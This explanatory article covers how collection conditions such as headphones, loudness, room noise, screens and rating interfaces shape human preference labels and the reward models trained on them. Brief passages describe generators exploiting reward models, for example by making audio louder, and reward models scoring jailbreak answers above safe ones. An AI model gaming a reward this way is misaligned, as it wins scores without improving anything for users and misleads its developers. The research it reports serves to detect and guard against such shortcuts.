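# Hidden Context in Human Feedback from Devices, Interfaces and Viewing and Listening Conditions

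## What is hidden context in human feedback?

Hidden context in human feedback is anything that affects a person's judgment of an AI system's output but does not reach the model that learns from that judgment. Developers of chatbots, image generators and music generators ask large numbers of people, called *raters*, which of two outputs is better or how good a single output is, and train their systems on the answers. The answers depend on the outputs and also on the *collection conditions*: the rater's headphones or screen, the room, the layout of the form, which output came first, and how long the rater has been working. Datasets seldom record these conditions, and the models that learn from the datasets rarely receive them.

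### One comparison, from screen to dataset

Music Arena is a public website where anyone can type a description of a piece of music, hear a track from each of two AI systems, and vote. The paper *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of one vote. The rater had asked for a Celtic punk song about the site. One system finished about 25 seconds before the other, and the site held its track back so that speed would not sway the vote. Track A ran for 192 seconds and track B for 30. The rater played 22 seconds of A, all of B, and then another 26 seconds of A. The vote for A came less than two seconds after the rater paused it, and 82 seconds after the first play. The site hides track lengths, but B had played to the end, and the rater described it as "lower quality and shorter".

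The log records the prompt, the two audio files, the time of every play and pause, the vote, the comments and a scrambled user identifier. Its entries for the vote, the rater and the session have no field for headphones or loudspeakers, volume, or noise in the room, so someone listening through a laptop on a train leaves the same kind of record as someone with studio monitors.

More context is lost when researchers turn such logs into training and test data. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, started with 2,800 Music Arena logs and kept 1,340 pairs after removing failed generations, ties and votes that both tracks were bad. They dropped the ties because users may differ in how large a difference they need before choosing a track. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, kept the ties and used 699 pairs from the site to help train and test a model that scores music.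 That model takes in a text prompt and an audio clip, but not the play and pause times that the site recorded. For a vote like the one on the punk song, the model would receive all of track A, although the rater heard at most 49 seconds of it.

The 699 pairs then join about 21,000 others from three collections judged by crowdworkers or professional musicians. In one of the three, MusicPrefs, the raters never saw the prompts, yet the model receives them along with the labels. When Kim and colleagues blanked out the MusicPrefs prompts and retrained TuneJury, its results on outside benchmarks moved by no more than three percentage points, up on some and down on others. It took this experiment to show that the missing context mattered little.

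### From labels to a reward model

The vote for track A is a *preference label*, the recorded choice of one output over another, or a tie. The main alternative is to rate one output at a time, usually on a five-point scale. The average of several people's ratings of the same item is its *mean opinion score*, or MOS. Rating items separately is convenient, but the meaning of "four out of five" varies between raters and between sessions, which is why Kim and colleagues built TuneJury on comparisons. A rater who compares two clips can apply the same standard to both, even if that standard changes from day to day.

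The two formats mix in practice. The TuneJury team converted musicians' ratings from one of its sources, SongEval, into pairs by matching songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point. Comparisons lose information too. People who compare chatbot answers often mark how strongly they prefer one, on a scale of five or eight steps. Developers commonly reduce this mark to a winner and a loser before training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

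Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, as having three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect preference labels and use them to train a *reward model*, which takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't score answers in this last step, so anything the reward model learned from the circumstances of their original judgments can shape the finished system.

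A simpler way for a developer to use the scores is to generate several outputs and keep the one that scores highest. Either way, trying to get a higher score can have side effects. Kim and colleagues adjusted the output of one music generator and raised its TuneJury score, but the music became less similar to a reference collection and matched its prompts less well.

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one output:

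$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two outputs. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$, a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

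Training fits the reward model's scores to the labels. For each label, the model scores both outputs, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that those scores assign to the rater's choice. With a gap of one point, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring output and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. Lowering the total penalty over many thousands of labels moves the scores towards values that make the raters' choices likely. The resulting scores can be quite accurate. On held-out comparisons where TuneJury's scores differed by 2.64 or more, the higher-scoring output was the human favourite about 97% of the time. Where they differed by 0.13 or less, the scores predicted the favourite no better than chance.

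Real gaps between generators can be small, however, which is one reason collection conditions matter. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) collected over two million votes on images from four generators and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to them. When people were asked simply which image they preferred, the top generator, Flux.1, scored 29.86 and the bottom one, Stable Diffusion, scored 21.99. (These scores correspond to $e^{s}$ in the formula above.) Flux.1 should therefore beat Stable Diffusion in $29.86/(29.86+21.99)$ of comparisons, or 58%. A condition that shifted choices between the two by eight percentage points would have as large an effect as the difference between the best and worst generators. People voted through mobile apps, in sessions that averaged 12.5 seconds and held up to three comparisons. These circumstances affected the scores to an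 unknown degree, and someone who saw only the scores on a leaderboard would not know about them.

The formula has no term for the order of presentation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explicitly state the assumption that each pair has one fixed probability that raters prefer A to B, whatever order they see them in. Under this assumption, if raters choose A 60% of the time when it is on the left, they also choose it 60% of the time when it is on the right.

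An interface can create hidden context. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected more than half a million comparisons through a web app that shows a user two images, replaces the rejected one and leaves the winner on screen. In a run of comparisons, the user therefore keeps comparing an image they have already chosen with a new one. PickScore, the scoring model trained on this data, receives the prompt and the two images, but no information about which image the user had already chosen.

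### The definition and what it covers

The term comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who define hidden context as any information that affects the preference labels but is not an input to the reward model. In their notation, an output $a$ has a utility $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. The probability that A beats B in the dataset is the share of contexts $z$ in which $u(A,z)$ is larger than $u(B,z)$, with ties counting half.

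Suppose that 60% of raters listen on phone speakers, where clip A sounds better, and 40% wear headphones, where clip B does. A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to them puts A ahead by about 0.4 points, for everybody, and a system that follows those scores will give headphone listeners the clip they like less. (With more than two outputs, the paper proves, the reward model ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count.)

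Besides the device, $z$ can stand for other things, such as the rater's identity. The paper gives the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all customers' pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which seriously harms the minority who need it.

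Hidden context can also be the question the rater was answering. The AI company Anthropic published a dataset in which some labels mark the more helpful of two answers and others mark the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all the labels gets no information about which kind each one is. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

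The conditions under which people give feedback are a case of what the paper calls partial observability, where the human can observe something that the AI system cannot. The paper gives the example of a rater whose preferences change with the day of the week. Headphones, screens, button layouts and fatigue also fit this description, though the paper's experiments do not cover them.

Context can be recorded and still be hidden from a model. Music Arena stores play and pause times, but TuneJury does not take them as input. To make a condition visible to the model, someone has to record it and then feed it to the model. *Personalized Audio Quality Preference Prediction* (2023) took the first step for headphones. The researchers asked each listener for the brand and model, then looked up the impedance, frequency range and sensitivity. After they dropped listeners whose equipment they could not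 trace, they had 23 people and 2,000 comparisons.

Few datasets go that far. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He calls the design of the rating interface "more of an art than a science", and the book's open questions include how to measure an interface's effect in the data and whether repetitive labelling shifts a rater's preferences.

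### What a condition can do to a label

A collection condition can add random noise, push all choices one way, or favour outputs that have a particular property. In terms of the Bradley–Terry model, the gap that a rater acts on is something like

$$(s_A-s_B)+c+w\,(f_A-f_B)+\text{noise}$$

where $c$ is a push towards whichever output sits in the favoured position, $f$ measures some property of an output, such as its loudness or length, and $w$ is the extra weight that the condition gives to that property.

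Noise makes choices less consistent. If distracted raters choose at random on one comparison in five, an output that would have won 73% of the time wins 68%, and the gap between the two outputs' fitted rewards shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. The better output still wins more often, and the main drawback is that the developer needs more labels to be sure of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if the unseen influences are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks the outputs by average utility.

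Hidden context can push judgments in one direction regardless of what the outputs are. If raters favor the clip they hear first by 0.2 points, they will choose it over an identical second clip 55% of the time instead of 50%. This does limited damage when every system's clips come first equally often, but when one system always comes first, the preference inflates that system's scores from the reward model. Ratings have a similar problem. A rater in a generous mood may mark everything half a point higher, which preserves the ranking within that session but distorts any comparison with items from another session.

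Conditions that make raters favour a property of what they are judging are harder to deal with. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) reports on 2,325 judgments of routes for a robot driving near a person, some made in virtual reality and some in two flat-screen views. On the flat screens, participants preferred shorter and more direct routes, which sometimes took the robot closer to the person. Shuffling the order of the routes or hiring more raters would not remove this difference, because it is tied to properties of the routes themselves. A reward model trained on the judgments would learn it as a preference for short routes.

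Such a difference isn't necessarily an error. An *artifact* is the part of a label that comes from the collection conditions rather than the quality being judged, and a developer would want to remove it. But a robot that brushes past is probably more alarming at life size than on a monitor. If so, the flat-screen raters were missing something that people in the same corridor as the robot would feel, and the virtual-reality labels are the better guide to what those people want. The flat-screen labels could be the better guide to what an operator watching robots from a control room wants.

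Speech raises the same difficulty. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), raters needed 136 seconds per trial when they heard the responses and 79 when they read them, because audio plays at a fixed pace. If long spoken answers make listeners impatient, a developer of a voice assistant should want the labels to reflect that, but the same effect would be an artifact in labels used to train a text chatbot. Whether to standardise the rating conditions or sample those that users will encounter therefore depends on where people will use the system.

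## How do headphones, loudness and background noise change judgments of sound?

Every rater receives the same audio file, but what each one hears depends on their room, equipment and volume setting. Background noise covers faint sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called *masking*, so a rater on a bus may miss a hiss that is obvious in a quiet study. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (Dick, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) analyses scores that 42 trained listeners gave to clips with pre-echo, a smear of noise just before a sharp sound such as a clap. On a scale from 0 to 100, full musical mixes scored about 20 points higher than solo castanets or hand clapping with the same damage. The researchers attribute this to the other instruments masking the smear. Those instruments were part of the recording, but traffic outside a rater's window can hide a fault in the same way.

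Loudspeakers as small as a phone's cannot move enough air to produce deep bass, so a rater using one hears neither the low hum that spoils a recording nor the bass line that other listeners enjoy. A single loudspeaker also merges the left and right channels. In *ODAQ-Collection* (Wu, Torcoli and colleagues, 2026), student musicians wearing headphones heard stereo clips reduced to one channel and rated them "fair" on average, around the middle of the scale. A rater with a single loudspeaker could hardly have told these clips from the originals.

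The volume setting can make a clip sound better or worse. Human ears are less sensitive to bass and high treble at low volume, so music sounds fuller and brighter when a listener turns it up. But faint clicks and hiss also become easier to hear.

### Speech tests in noisy rooms

Much of the evidence on rooms comes from research on telephone speech. The International Telecommunication Union's Recommendation P.808 sets out how to run speech-quality tests with paid online raters. Naderi and Cutler built test software based on it in *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (2020). They warn that noise around a rater can mask the fault being tested, and that different listening devices can strongly influence perceived quality.

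*Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi, Möller and Mittag, 2018) reports an experiment in which 56 German speakers without hearing problems rated 80 speech clips on a five-point scale. The clips covered 20 kinds of damage. A standard laboratory had already collected 24 ratings of each clip, which served as the benchmark. Each participant did one session in the researchers' laboratory and one outside it. The laboratory was either quiet or filled with recorded noise from a café (62.7 decibels) or a street crossing (64.7 decibels). In the laboratory, participants listened both through their own phone and headphones and through a supplied phone with studio headphones. Outside, they used their own equipment in a living room, in a café, or wherever they liked.

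| Where people listened | Headphones | Rank correlation with benchmark | Typical gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet laboratory | own | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Quiet laboratory | studio | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Laboratory with café noise | own | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Laboratory with café noise | studio | 0.54 | 1.01 |
| Laboratory with street noise | own | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Laboratory with street noise | studio | 0.47 | 1.91 |
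| Living room | own | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Real café | own | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Place of their choice | own | 0.91 | 0.39 |

A rank correlation of 1 means both sets of scores rank the 20 kinds of damage in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The typical gap is the root-mean-square difference between the scores.

The choice of headphones hardly mattered in the quiet laboratory, but in noise the studio headphones did much worse than people's own. Most participants had brought in-ear models, which block outside sound, whereas the studio pair had open backs that let it in. Knowing which headphones a rater used is therefore of limited use without knowing how noisy the room was. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because in the noisy sessions everyone used their own headphones first and the studio pair last, and each person heard only one of the two noises through the studio pair.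 The gap of 1.91 is also so far from the other figures that it could be a misprint.

The choice of clips probably makes the effects look larger than usual. The researchers included 12 of the 20 kinds of damage because earlier online scores for them had differed significantly from laboratory scores.

Noise did more than add scatter. Naderi and colleagues fitted a formula to the difference between the scores that people gave outside the laboratory and the benchmark scores:

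$$\widehat{\Delta\text{MOS}} = 0.439 - 0.215\,L + 0.135\,Q$$

Here $L$ is an earlier laboratory rating of the clip's loudness and $Q$ is its overall quality, both from 1 to 5. A low $L$ usually meant that the clip was too quiet. Of two clips with the same overall quality, one with a loudness rating of 2 would gain 0.43 points relative to one with a rating of 4 when people rated them outside the laboratory. The pattern was stronger in the café than in the living room. The researchers assume that background noise hid the faults of quiet clips, though people may also have turned the volume up. The formula's average error is 0.91 points, so it predicts the direction of the shift better than it predicts any one score. In the previous section's terms, a noisy room changes the weight $w$ that raters give to a property of the clips.

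Zequeira Jiménez (2022), in *Influencing Factors in Speech Quality Assessment using Crowdsourcing*, puts the background noise limit for reliable speech quality scores somewhere between 43 and 50 decibels. The recorded café noise was at least 12 decibels above that limit. Listeners tolerated noise from a television show better than noise from street traffic.

Ordinary remote raters seem to match laboratory ratings reasonably well. Naderi and colleagues also compared ratings people gave in surroundings they had chosen with ratings the same group gave in a laboratory. The correlation rose to 0.96 and the gap fell to 0.25, so part of the 0.39 gap in the table comes from comparing different people. Naderi and Cutler screened raters' earphones and rooms before each session, and the overall scores correlated at 0.97 with a laboratory's, with a typical gap of 0.33 points. When raters judged the speech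 signal separately from the background noise, the correlation was still 0.93, but the gap was 0.73.

Gaps of this size are large compared with the differences between good systems. In a 2021 contest for noise-suppression software that used Naderi and Cutler's test, the winner scored 3.78 overall and the next four entries scored between 3.48 and 3.58. The low rank correlations in noise show that scores rose more for some kinds of damage than for others, so the noise changed the ranking as well as the scores.

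### Two laboratories with the same headphones

Scores can also differ between groups of listeners who use the same equipment. For *ODAQ*, Torcoli, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected scores for 240 audio clips from 14 expert listeners in Germany and 12 in the United States. Both laboratories used the same closed-back headphone model and software, in acoustically damped rooms. In each trial, listeners compared several processed versions of a clip with the original and scored them from 0 to 100. Two of the versions were muffled "anchors", which serve as reference points for the lower part of the scale.

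The American scores for the anchors were roughly 6 to 12 points higher. On a five-point scale that would be about a quarter to half a point, comparable to the gap between scores given in a living room and in a standard laboratory. The difference shrank as quality rose, and the two laboratories' scores agreed almost perfectly for sound with parts of the frequency spectrum missing.

Torcoli and colleagues suggest that German and English speakers may attach different meanings to labels such as "poor" and "fair". In a related study by Zequeira Jiménez, English and Spanish speakers rated German speech online. Their scores correlated strongly with laboratory scores but were biased, and a linear correction removed the bias. Playback level could also have differed between the ODAQ laboratories, because each listener set their own volume during training.

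Dick and colleagues repeated the test in a third laboratory with 16 American students and the same model of headphones. The students' scores were slightly higher again. The researchers had trained the students in two groups of eight and deliberately called the muffled clips "anchors" with only one group. That group scored the muffled clips more than ten points lower when they served as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled clips. The other group did not show this bias. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, but using that one word in training seems to have shifted some scores by about as much as the German and American laboratories differed.

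This makes it hard to measure the effect of equipment by comparing existing groups of raters. If headphone users in one country gave scores ten points higher than phone users in another, differences in language and training could explain the whole gap.

### A difference of six decibels

The cleanest evidence on loudness comes from *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), an audit by researchers at Netflix and the University of Illinois. It tested six speech judges, which are AI models that rate the quality of speech in place of human raters. Developers can use these ratings to compare systems or provide rewards in training.

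The team had one of four text-to-speech systems read each of 80 sentences and set every clip to −30 LUFS, a unit of average loudness adjusted for human hearing. They then made copies that were 3 or 6 decibels quieter or louder. To change the level by $g$ decibels, they multiplied the whole signal by $10^{g/20}$, so the loudest copy has about twice the amplitude of the −30 LUFS clip. The words, voice and faults are the same in every version of a clip.

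Fifteen people with native or near-native English heard 12 pairs in which one clip was 6 decibels louder, in random order. They chose the clip with better "overall naturalness and speech quality" or declared a tie. Counting a tie as half a choice, they picked the louder clip at a rate of 0.612. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a score gap:

$$s_{\text{loud}}-s_{\text{ref}}=\ln\frac{0.612}{1-0.612}\approx 0.46$$

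That is more than the gap of about 0.31 between the best and worst image generators in the previous section. However, the figure is based on 88 judgments of only 12 pairs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.548 to 0.671, or from 0.19 to 0.71 as a Bradley–Terry gap. The listeners probably preferred the louder clips, but how strongly is uncertain.

Five of the six judges can compare two clips, and all five also favoured the louder one. They did so at an average rate of 0.578, a gap of about 0.31. The effect was much weaker when judges scored one clip at a time, which five of the six can do.

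| Judge | Rate of choosing the clip 6 dB louder | Score change, 6 dB louder | Score change, 6 dB quieter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 0.616* | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| SQ-LLM | 0.591* | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| UniSRM | 0.575* | +0.09* | +0.04 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 0.566* | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| SpeechJudge-GRM | 0.541* | – | – |
| SpeechJudge-BTRM | – | −0.12 | −0.54* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The score changes cannot be compared between rows, because the Gemini models score from 1 to 10, UniSRM and SQ-LLM from 1 to 5, and SpeechJudge-BTRM on an open-ended scale.

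Ratings on a coarse scale can miss a small preference. SQ-LLM gave the reference and the louder copies the same average score, but favoured the copy that was 6 decibels louder in direct comparisons. Smaller loudness changes had less effect in these comparisons too. At 3 decibels, only Gemini-3.1-pro significantly favoured the louder clip (0.528).

SpeechJudge-BTRM is the closest of the six to the reward models described in the previous section, because its developers trained it on human preference labels with the Bradley–Terry model. Making a clip louder did not raise its score, but making it 6 decibels quieter lowered the score by 0.54. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to a 63% chance that the reference beats an identical but quieter clip. The audit cannot show whether this penalty was learned from the human labels or came from the underlying audio model.

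Developers can't rely on a judge's written explanation to reveal the influence of loudness. The UniSRM explanations that the team checked mentioned naturalness and prosody constantly, but they never used the words "loud", "loudness" or "volume", and fewer than 1% of them mentioned amplitude, decibels or level.

Huo and colleagues call the preference for louder clips a shortcut, because turning up a clip does not improve the speech. People showed this preference at least as strongly as the judges did, so better agreement with human raters would not remove it. Users can turn up the volume themselves, so a speech system that wins comparisons by being louder gives them nothing. However, European broadcasters aim for −23 LUFS, which makes the reference clips quiet and the louder copies, at −24, close to normal. The listeners may have been avoiding speech that was too quiet to hear comfortably.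 Whether people would also prefer a clip at −17 LUFS to one at −23 remains open.

In a preference dataset, one system's clips can be consistently louder than another's. If the difference is 6 decibels, the louder system would, by this estimate, win about 61% of comparisons even if the two were equally good.

### Loudness in a music reward model

A generator could learn to exploit such a preference during training, and one music project guarded against this. In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) present a method for tuning generators towards a chosen reward. For one reward, they trained a model on 2,301 human ratings of 1,676 music clips. They worried that the generator might "trick" this reward model through simple operations that do not improve the music, and they focused on loudness.

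To remedy this, they used *peak normalisation*, which rescales each ten-second chunk so that its largest value always has the same size. They tested peaks of 1 and 0.5 on held-out ratings, and the 0.5 version was much better at ranking clips made from the same prompt. It was slightly worse than a version without normalisation, but the team kept it because the reward no longer depended on the overall level.

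The two targets differ by a factor of two in amplitude, or 6 decibels, the same gap as in the speech audit. Rescaling the same music by that amount changed how well the model agreed with people, which suggests that its audio encoder is sensitive to level. The slight loss from normalising could mean that louder clips had earned somewhat higher human ratings, but with about 250 held-out clips, the loss could also be due to chance.

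Peak normalisation prevents only the simplest way of making a clip louder, which is turning up the volume. A producer can also compress a track, raising its quiet passages without raising its peaks, so that it sounds louder at the same peak value. A generator could learn to do the same. Matching clips by LUFS, as the ODAQ and speech-audit teams did, comes closer to equal perceived loudness. Normalising the reward model's input also does not change the labels. If raters gave higher marks to louder clips, the model can still learn to reward some other property that loud clips share, such as dense instrumentation.

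### Listening equipment in published datasets

Few large audio datasets would allow anyone to check for these effects. Wu and colleagues write that datasets built through online work or outside vendors often involve uncontrolled listening environments. Their examples include NISQA and SOMOS, two collections of speech ratings, and Audiobox Aesthetics, which covers speech, music and other sounds. Polzehl, Naderi and colleagues write in *Robustness in Speech Quality Assessment and Temporal Training Expiry in Mobile Crowdsourcing Environments* that when people rate on their phones, the headphones "cannot be known". Zequeira Jiménez, Naderi and Möller say in *Evaluating Acoustic Features from Web Audio Recordings* that there is too little information about background noise to judge whether ratings are valid.

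Music datasets are no better documented. Bai and colleagues describe where their prompts and clips came from, how many people rated them and on what scale, but not what the raters listened with. Music Arena's logs have no field for listening equipment either, although the headphone study in the previous section shows that it is possible to ask listeners about it.

ODAQ is an exception because the exact headphones and the rooms are documented for three of its laboratory tests. The collection now holds 18,984 individual ratings. Nearly all the laboratory listeners were audio professionals or students with ear training, working in quiet rooms. Their scores are a good record of which faults are audible under those conditions, but they don't predict well what someone would notice when listening on a phone on a train.

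## How do screens, brightness and room light change judgments of images and video?

A rater looking at a picture on a phone may miss blur that a rater at a desktop monitor sees. The phone shows the same file smaller, and the eye can't resolve detail below a certain size. Screen brightness, room light and the type of display panel also affect what a rater can see. The best evidence on these effects comes from research on compressed video. Researchers know much less about whether screens change which AI-generated image people prefer.

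### What limits the detail a viewer can see

The eye's view of a picture depends on how many of its pixels fit into one degree of the visual field. (A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.) For a picture with $p$ pixels per inch, seen from $d$ inches away, the number is roughly

$$\text{pixels per degree}\approx\frac{p\,d}{57.3}$$

People with normal eyesight can make out details about a sixtieth of a degree across, so pixels start to blend together above about 60 per degree. If an image 1,024 pixels wide fills the 2.5-inch width of a phone held 13 inches away, the rater sees 93 pixels per degree. On a desktop monitor with 92 pixels per inch, seen from 24 inches, the same image at its normal size has 39 pixels per degree. Grain one pixel wide can be visible on the monitor, but it blends into its surroundings on the phone.

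Viewing a large image on a small, dense screen has essentially the same effect as shrinking it, according to *High Resolution Image Quality Database* (Huang, Wan and Korhonen, 2024). The paper gives the example of a photograph 2,880 pixels wide that looks clean and sharp when shrunk to 512 pixels, although a patch cut from it at full size is obviously blurry.

Eyes are also worse at picking out fine detail in dim light, so turning down the screen can hide faults. Room light can hide them too, because it reflects off the glass and adds a similar amount of light to every part of the picture, which reduces contrast most in the dark parts. If a screen's white measures 500 nits, the standard unit of screen brightness, and its black measures 0.5, white is 1,000 times as bright as black. If reflections add 5 nits to both, the ratio drops to 505/5.5, or about 92. This can hide shadow detail and *banding*,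 the visible steps that compression leaves in smooth gradients. High dynamic range (HDR) screens have brighter highlights and often deeper blacks, so they can reveal differences that an ordinary screen cannot show.

### The same photographs at three sizes

In *KonX*, Wiedemann, Hosu and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of image size from differences between pictures by having people rate the same 420 photographs at widths of 2,048, 1,024 and 512 pixels. The raters were 18 freelancers with a background in photography or graphic design, and each rated every version twice on a scale from 1 to 100. The software showed each image pixel as one screen pixel, so the smaller versions took up less of the screen.

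The rank correlation between the two versions' scores was 0.97 when one version was twice as wide as the other, and 0.93 when it was four times as wide. Mid-quality photographs gained the most from being small, because shrinking them hid blur and compression faults, while bad photographs looked bad at every size. A flawless photograph can look better when it is larger, because more of its detail is visible. In the first section's formula, size changes the weight $w$ that raters give to fine detail, rather than just adding a constant to every score.

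All the raters used screens larger than 14 inches, and the researchers excluded anyone using a smartphone. The widest gap in the experiment is still a fair guide to how phones compare with monitors. At a normal viewing distance, a picture that fills the width of a 24-inch monitor covers about 47 degrees, roughly four times the angle of one that fills the width of an upright phone. If size were the only difference, people would rank photographs in much the same order on phones and monitors, but with changes in the middle of the scale.

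Differences in image size can cause more trouble for models trained on ratings than for people. The quality predictor KonCept was trained on images 512 pixels wide. On photographs from one of the two sources, its predictions had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.88 at that width and 0.68 at 2,048 pixels.

### Compressed video on televisions, tablets and phones

Video compression saves data by discarding fine detail, which leaves blur, blocks and banding. How visible these faults are depends strongly on the screen. For *A Subjective Dataset for Multi-Screen Video Streaming Applications*, Barman, Reznik and Martini (2023) had 26 people rate compressed versions of three short clips on a 55-inch television, a 12.4-inch tablet and a 6.1-inch phone. A video almost always scored highest on the phone, where even the worst videos generally rated at least "fair", or 3 out of 5. Scores were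 slightly lower on the tablet and could be much lower on the television.

The size of the picture in the visual field explains only part of the difference in scores between devices. At the distances in the experiment, a full-HD video had about 98 pixels per degree on the phone and 57 on both the tablet and the television, yet the tablet's scores were closer to the phone's. Participants watched each clip on all three devices and scored it separately for each. They may have expected more of a large television, or noticed other differences between the displays.

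*The effect of viewing distance and display peak luminance* (Hammou, Krasula and colleagues, 2024) controlled distance and brightness more tightly. Thirty people in a dark room compared compressed HDR videos on two 55-inch televisions. A chinrest kept them at 1.6 or 3.2 screen heights away, which gave 60 or 120 pixels per degree. The average brightness was 51 nits in some trials and 5.6 in others. Participants chose the video that was closer to the original, which they could view by holding down a key.

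The researchers converted 25,762 choices into a scale on which people pick the better video 75% of the time when the gap is one unit, and 91% of the time when it is two. At the lowest resolution and data rate, videos scored over two units worse on a bright, nearby screen than on a dim screen further away. One animated clip needed 8.5 megabits per second to score 9 out of 10 on the near, bright screen, but 1.7 on the distant, dim one. Overall, distance accounted for about 10% of the variation in scores, and brightness for 1.5%.

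### A quarter of a million choices on Android phones

Laboratory studies can test only a few devices. For *Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment*, Safonov and Vatolin (2026) collected about 250,000 comparisons from nearly 10,000 people on more than 300 Android device models. They made 650 compressed versions of 25 high-quality clips using several video encoders.

Participants installed an app that recorded the device model and its screen specifications. Once a second, it also logged the brightness setting and, if the phone had a light sensor, the light in the room. Participants watched two versions of a clip one after the other, full screen with the phone on its side, then chose the one with better visual quality or declared them equal. Two of each person's 12 comparisons had an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got them wrong.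 Every pair received at least 15 judgments.

Safonov and Vatolin split the votes by device, fitted Bradley–Terry scores to each group, and compared these with scores from people using large desktop monitors. Agreement was lowest for the smallest quarter of screens, higher for the middle half, and highest for the largest quarter. Scores from LCD phones matched the desktop scores much better than scores from what the paper calls "LED" phones, which probably means OLED, the other panel type in the dataset. The researchers point out that most desktop monitors are also LCDs, which render dark colours less well. For HDR videos, scores from phones with HDR screens matched the reference scores slightly better than scores from ordinary phones did.

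Votes cast on phones can be right even when they agree less with desktop scores, because an OLED screen may reveal faults in dark scenes that desktop viewers never saw. People with small screens may also agree less without favouring different videos. If they couldn't see the faults, they may have guessed more often, and random votes lower a correlation.

Brightness is harder to separate from the other conditions. By default, people used their own brightness setting, and someone in sunlight is likely to turn the screen up. The app could override this setting, and the researchers collected extra sessions at each phone's minimum and maximum brightness. These sessions would allow a direct comparison, but the paper doesn't report their results separately. Its findings on brightness come from a model fitted to the votes.

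### A model that takes viewing conditions as input

The Bradley–Terry model gives each video one score and does not account for the screen. Safonov and Vatolin replaced it with a *blade–chest* model, originally designed for contests in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each video $i$ still has a single quality score $q_i$, but the formula also includes a list $z$ of five viewing conditions: screen size, resolution, brightness, room light and panel type. The first section also used $z$ for this kind of hidden context, which is now an input to the model.

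Two small neural networks, $f_c$ and $f_b$, convert a video's score and the viewing conditions into two points, its "chest" and its "blade". A video tends to win if its blade lands close to the other's chest while the other's blade misses:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j\mid z)=\sigma\!\left(\lVert f_c(q_i,z)-f_b(q_j,z)\rVert^2-\lVert f_c(q_j,z)-f_b(q_i,z)\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the same function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. A simple case shows what the extra input can do. If each network outputs one number, with $f_c=k(z)+q/2$ and $f_b=q/2$, the expression in brackets reduces to

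$$2k(z)\,(q_i-q_j)$$

This model multiplies the Bradley–Terry gap by a factor that depends on the screen. The factor might be high on a large, bright screen, where small differences in quality would produce lopsided votes. It might be close to zero on a small, dim screen, where people would choose almost at random.

The real networks can learn more complicated relationships, but each video still has only one score. If two videos have the same score, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred on every screen. So if one has banding that shows up on OLED phones and the other has blur that shows up on large screens, the model can't predict that viewers' preference will depend on the screen.

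The researchers used the fitted model to adapt 32 existing quality predictors. For each predictor, they trained a small network that takes the predictor's score for a video and the viewing conditions, and outputs a new score. They trained the networks on randomly generated combinations of conditions as well as real videos, so that the networks could handle phones not in the data. They tested the networks on votes from three common phones, which they had left out of training.

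| Quality predictor | Redmi Note 13 | Galaxy A55 | Redmi Note 8 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMAF | 0.509 → 0.600 | 0.498 → 0.595 | 0.548 → 0.572 |
| LPIPS | 0.308 → 0.652 | 0.404 → 0.548 | 0.313 → 0.631 |
| PSNR | 0.469 → 0.478 | 0.448 → 0.491 | 0.501 → 0.430 |

The figures are Kendall correlations, which equal the share of pairs that a predictor orders the same way as the voters minus the share it orders the opposite way. Ignoring ties, Netflix's predictor VMAF went from matching the voters on about 75% of pairs to 80% on the first phone. LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network, improved far more. PSNR, a simple measure of pixel errors, got worse on one phone. Across all 32 predictors and three phones, agreement with the voters improved in 83 of 96 cases.

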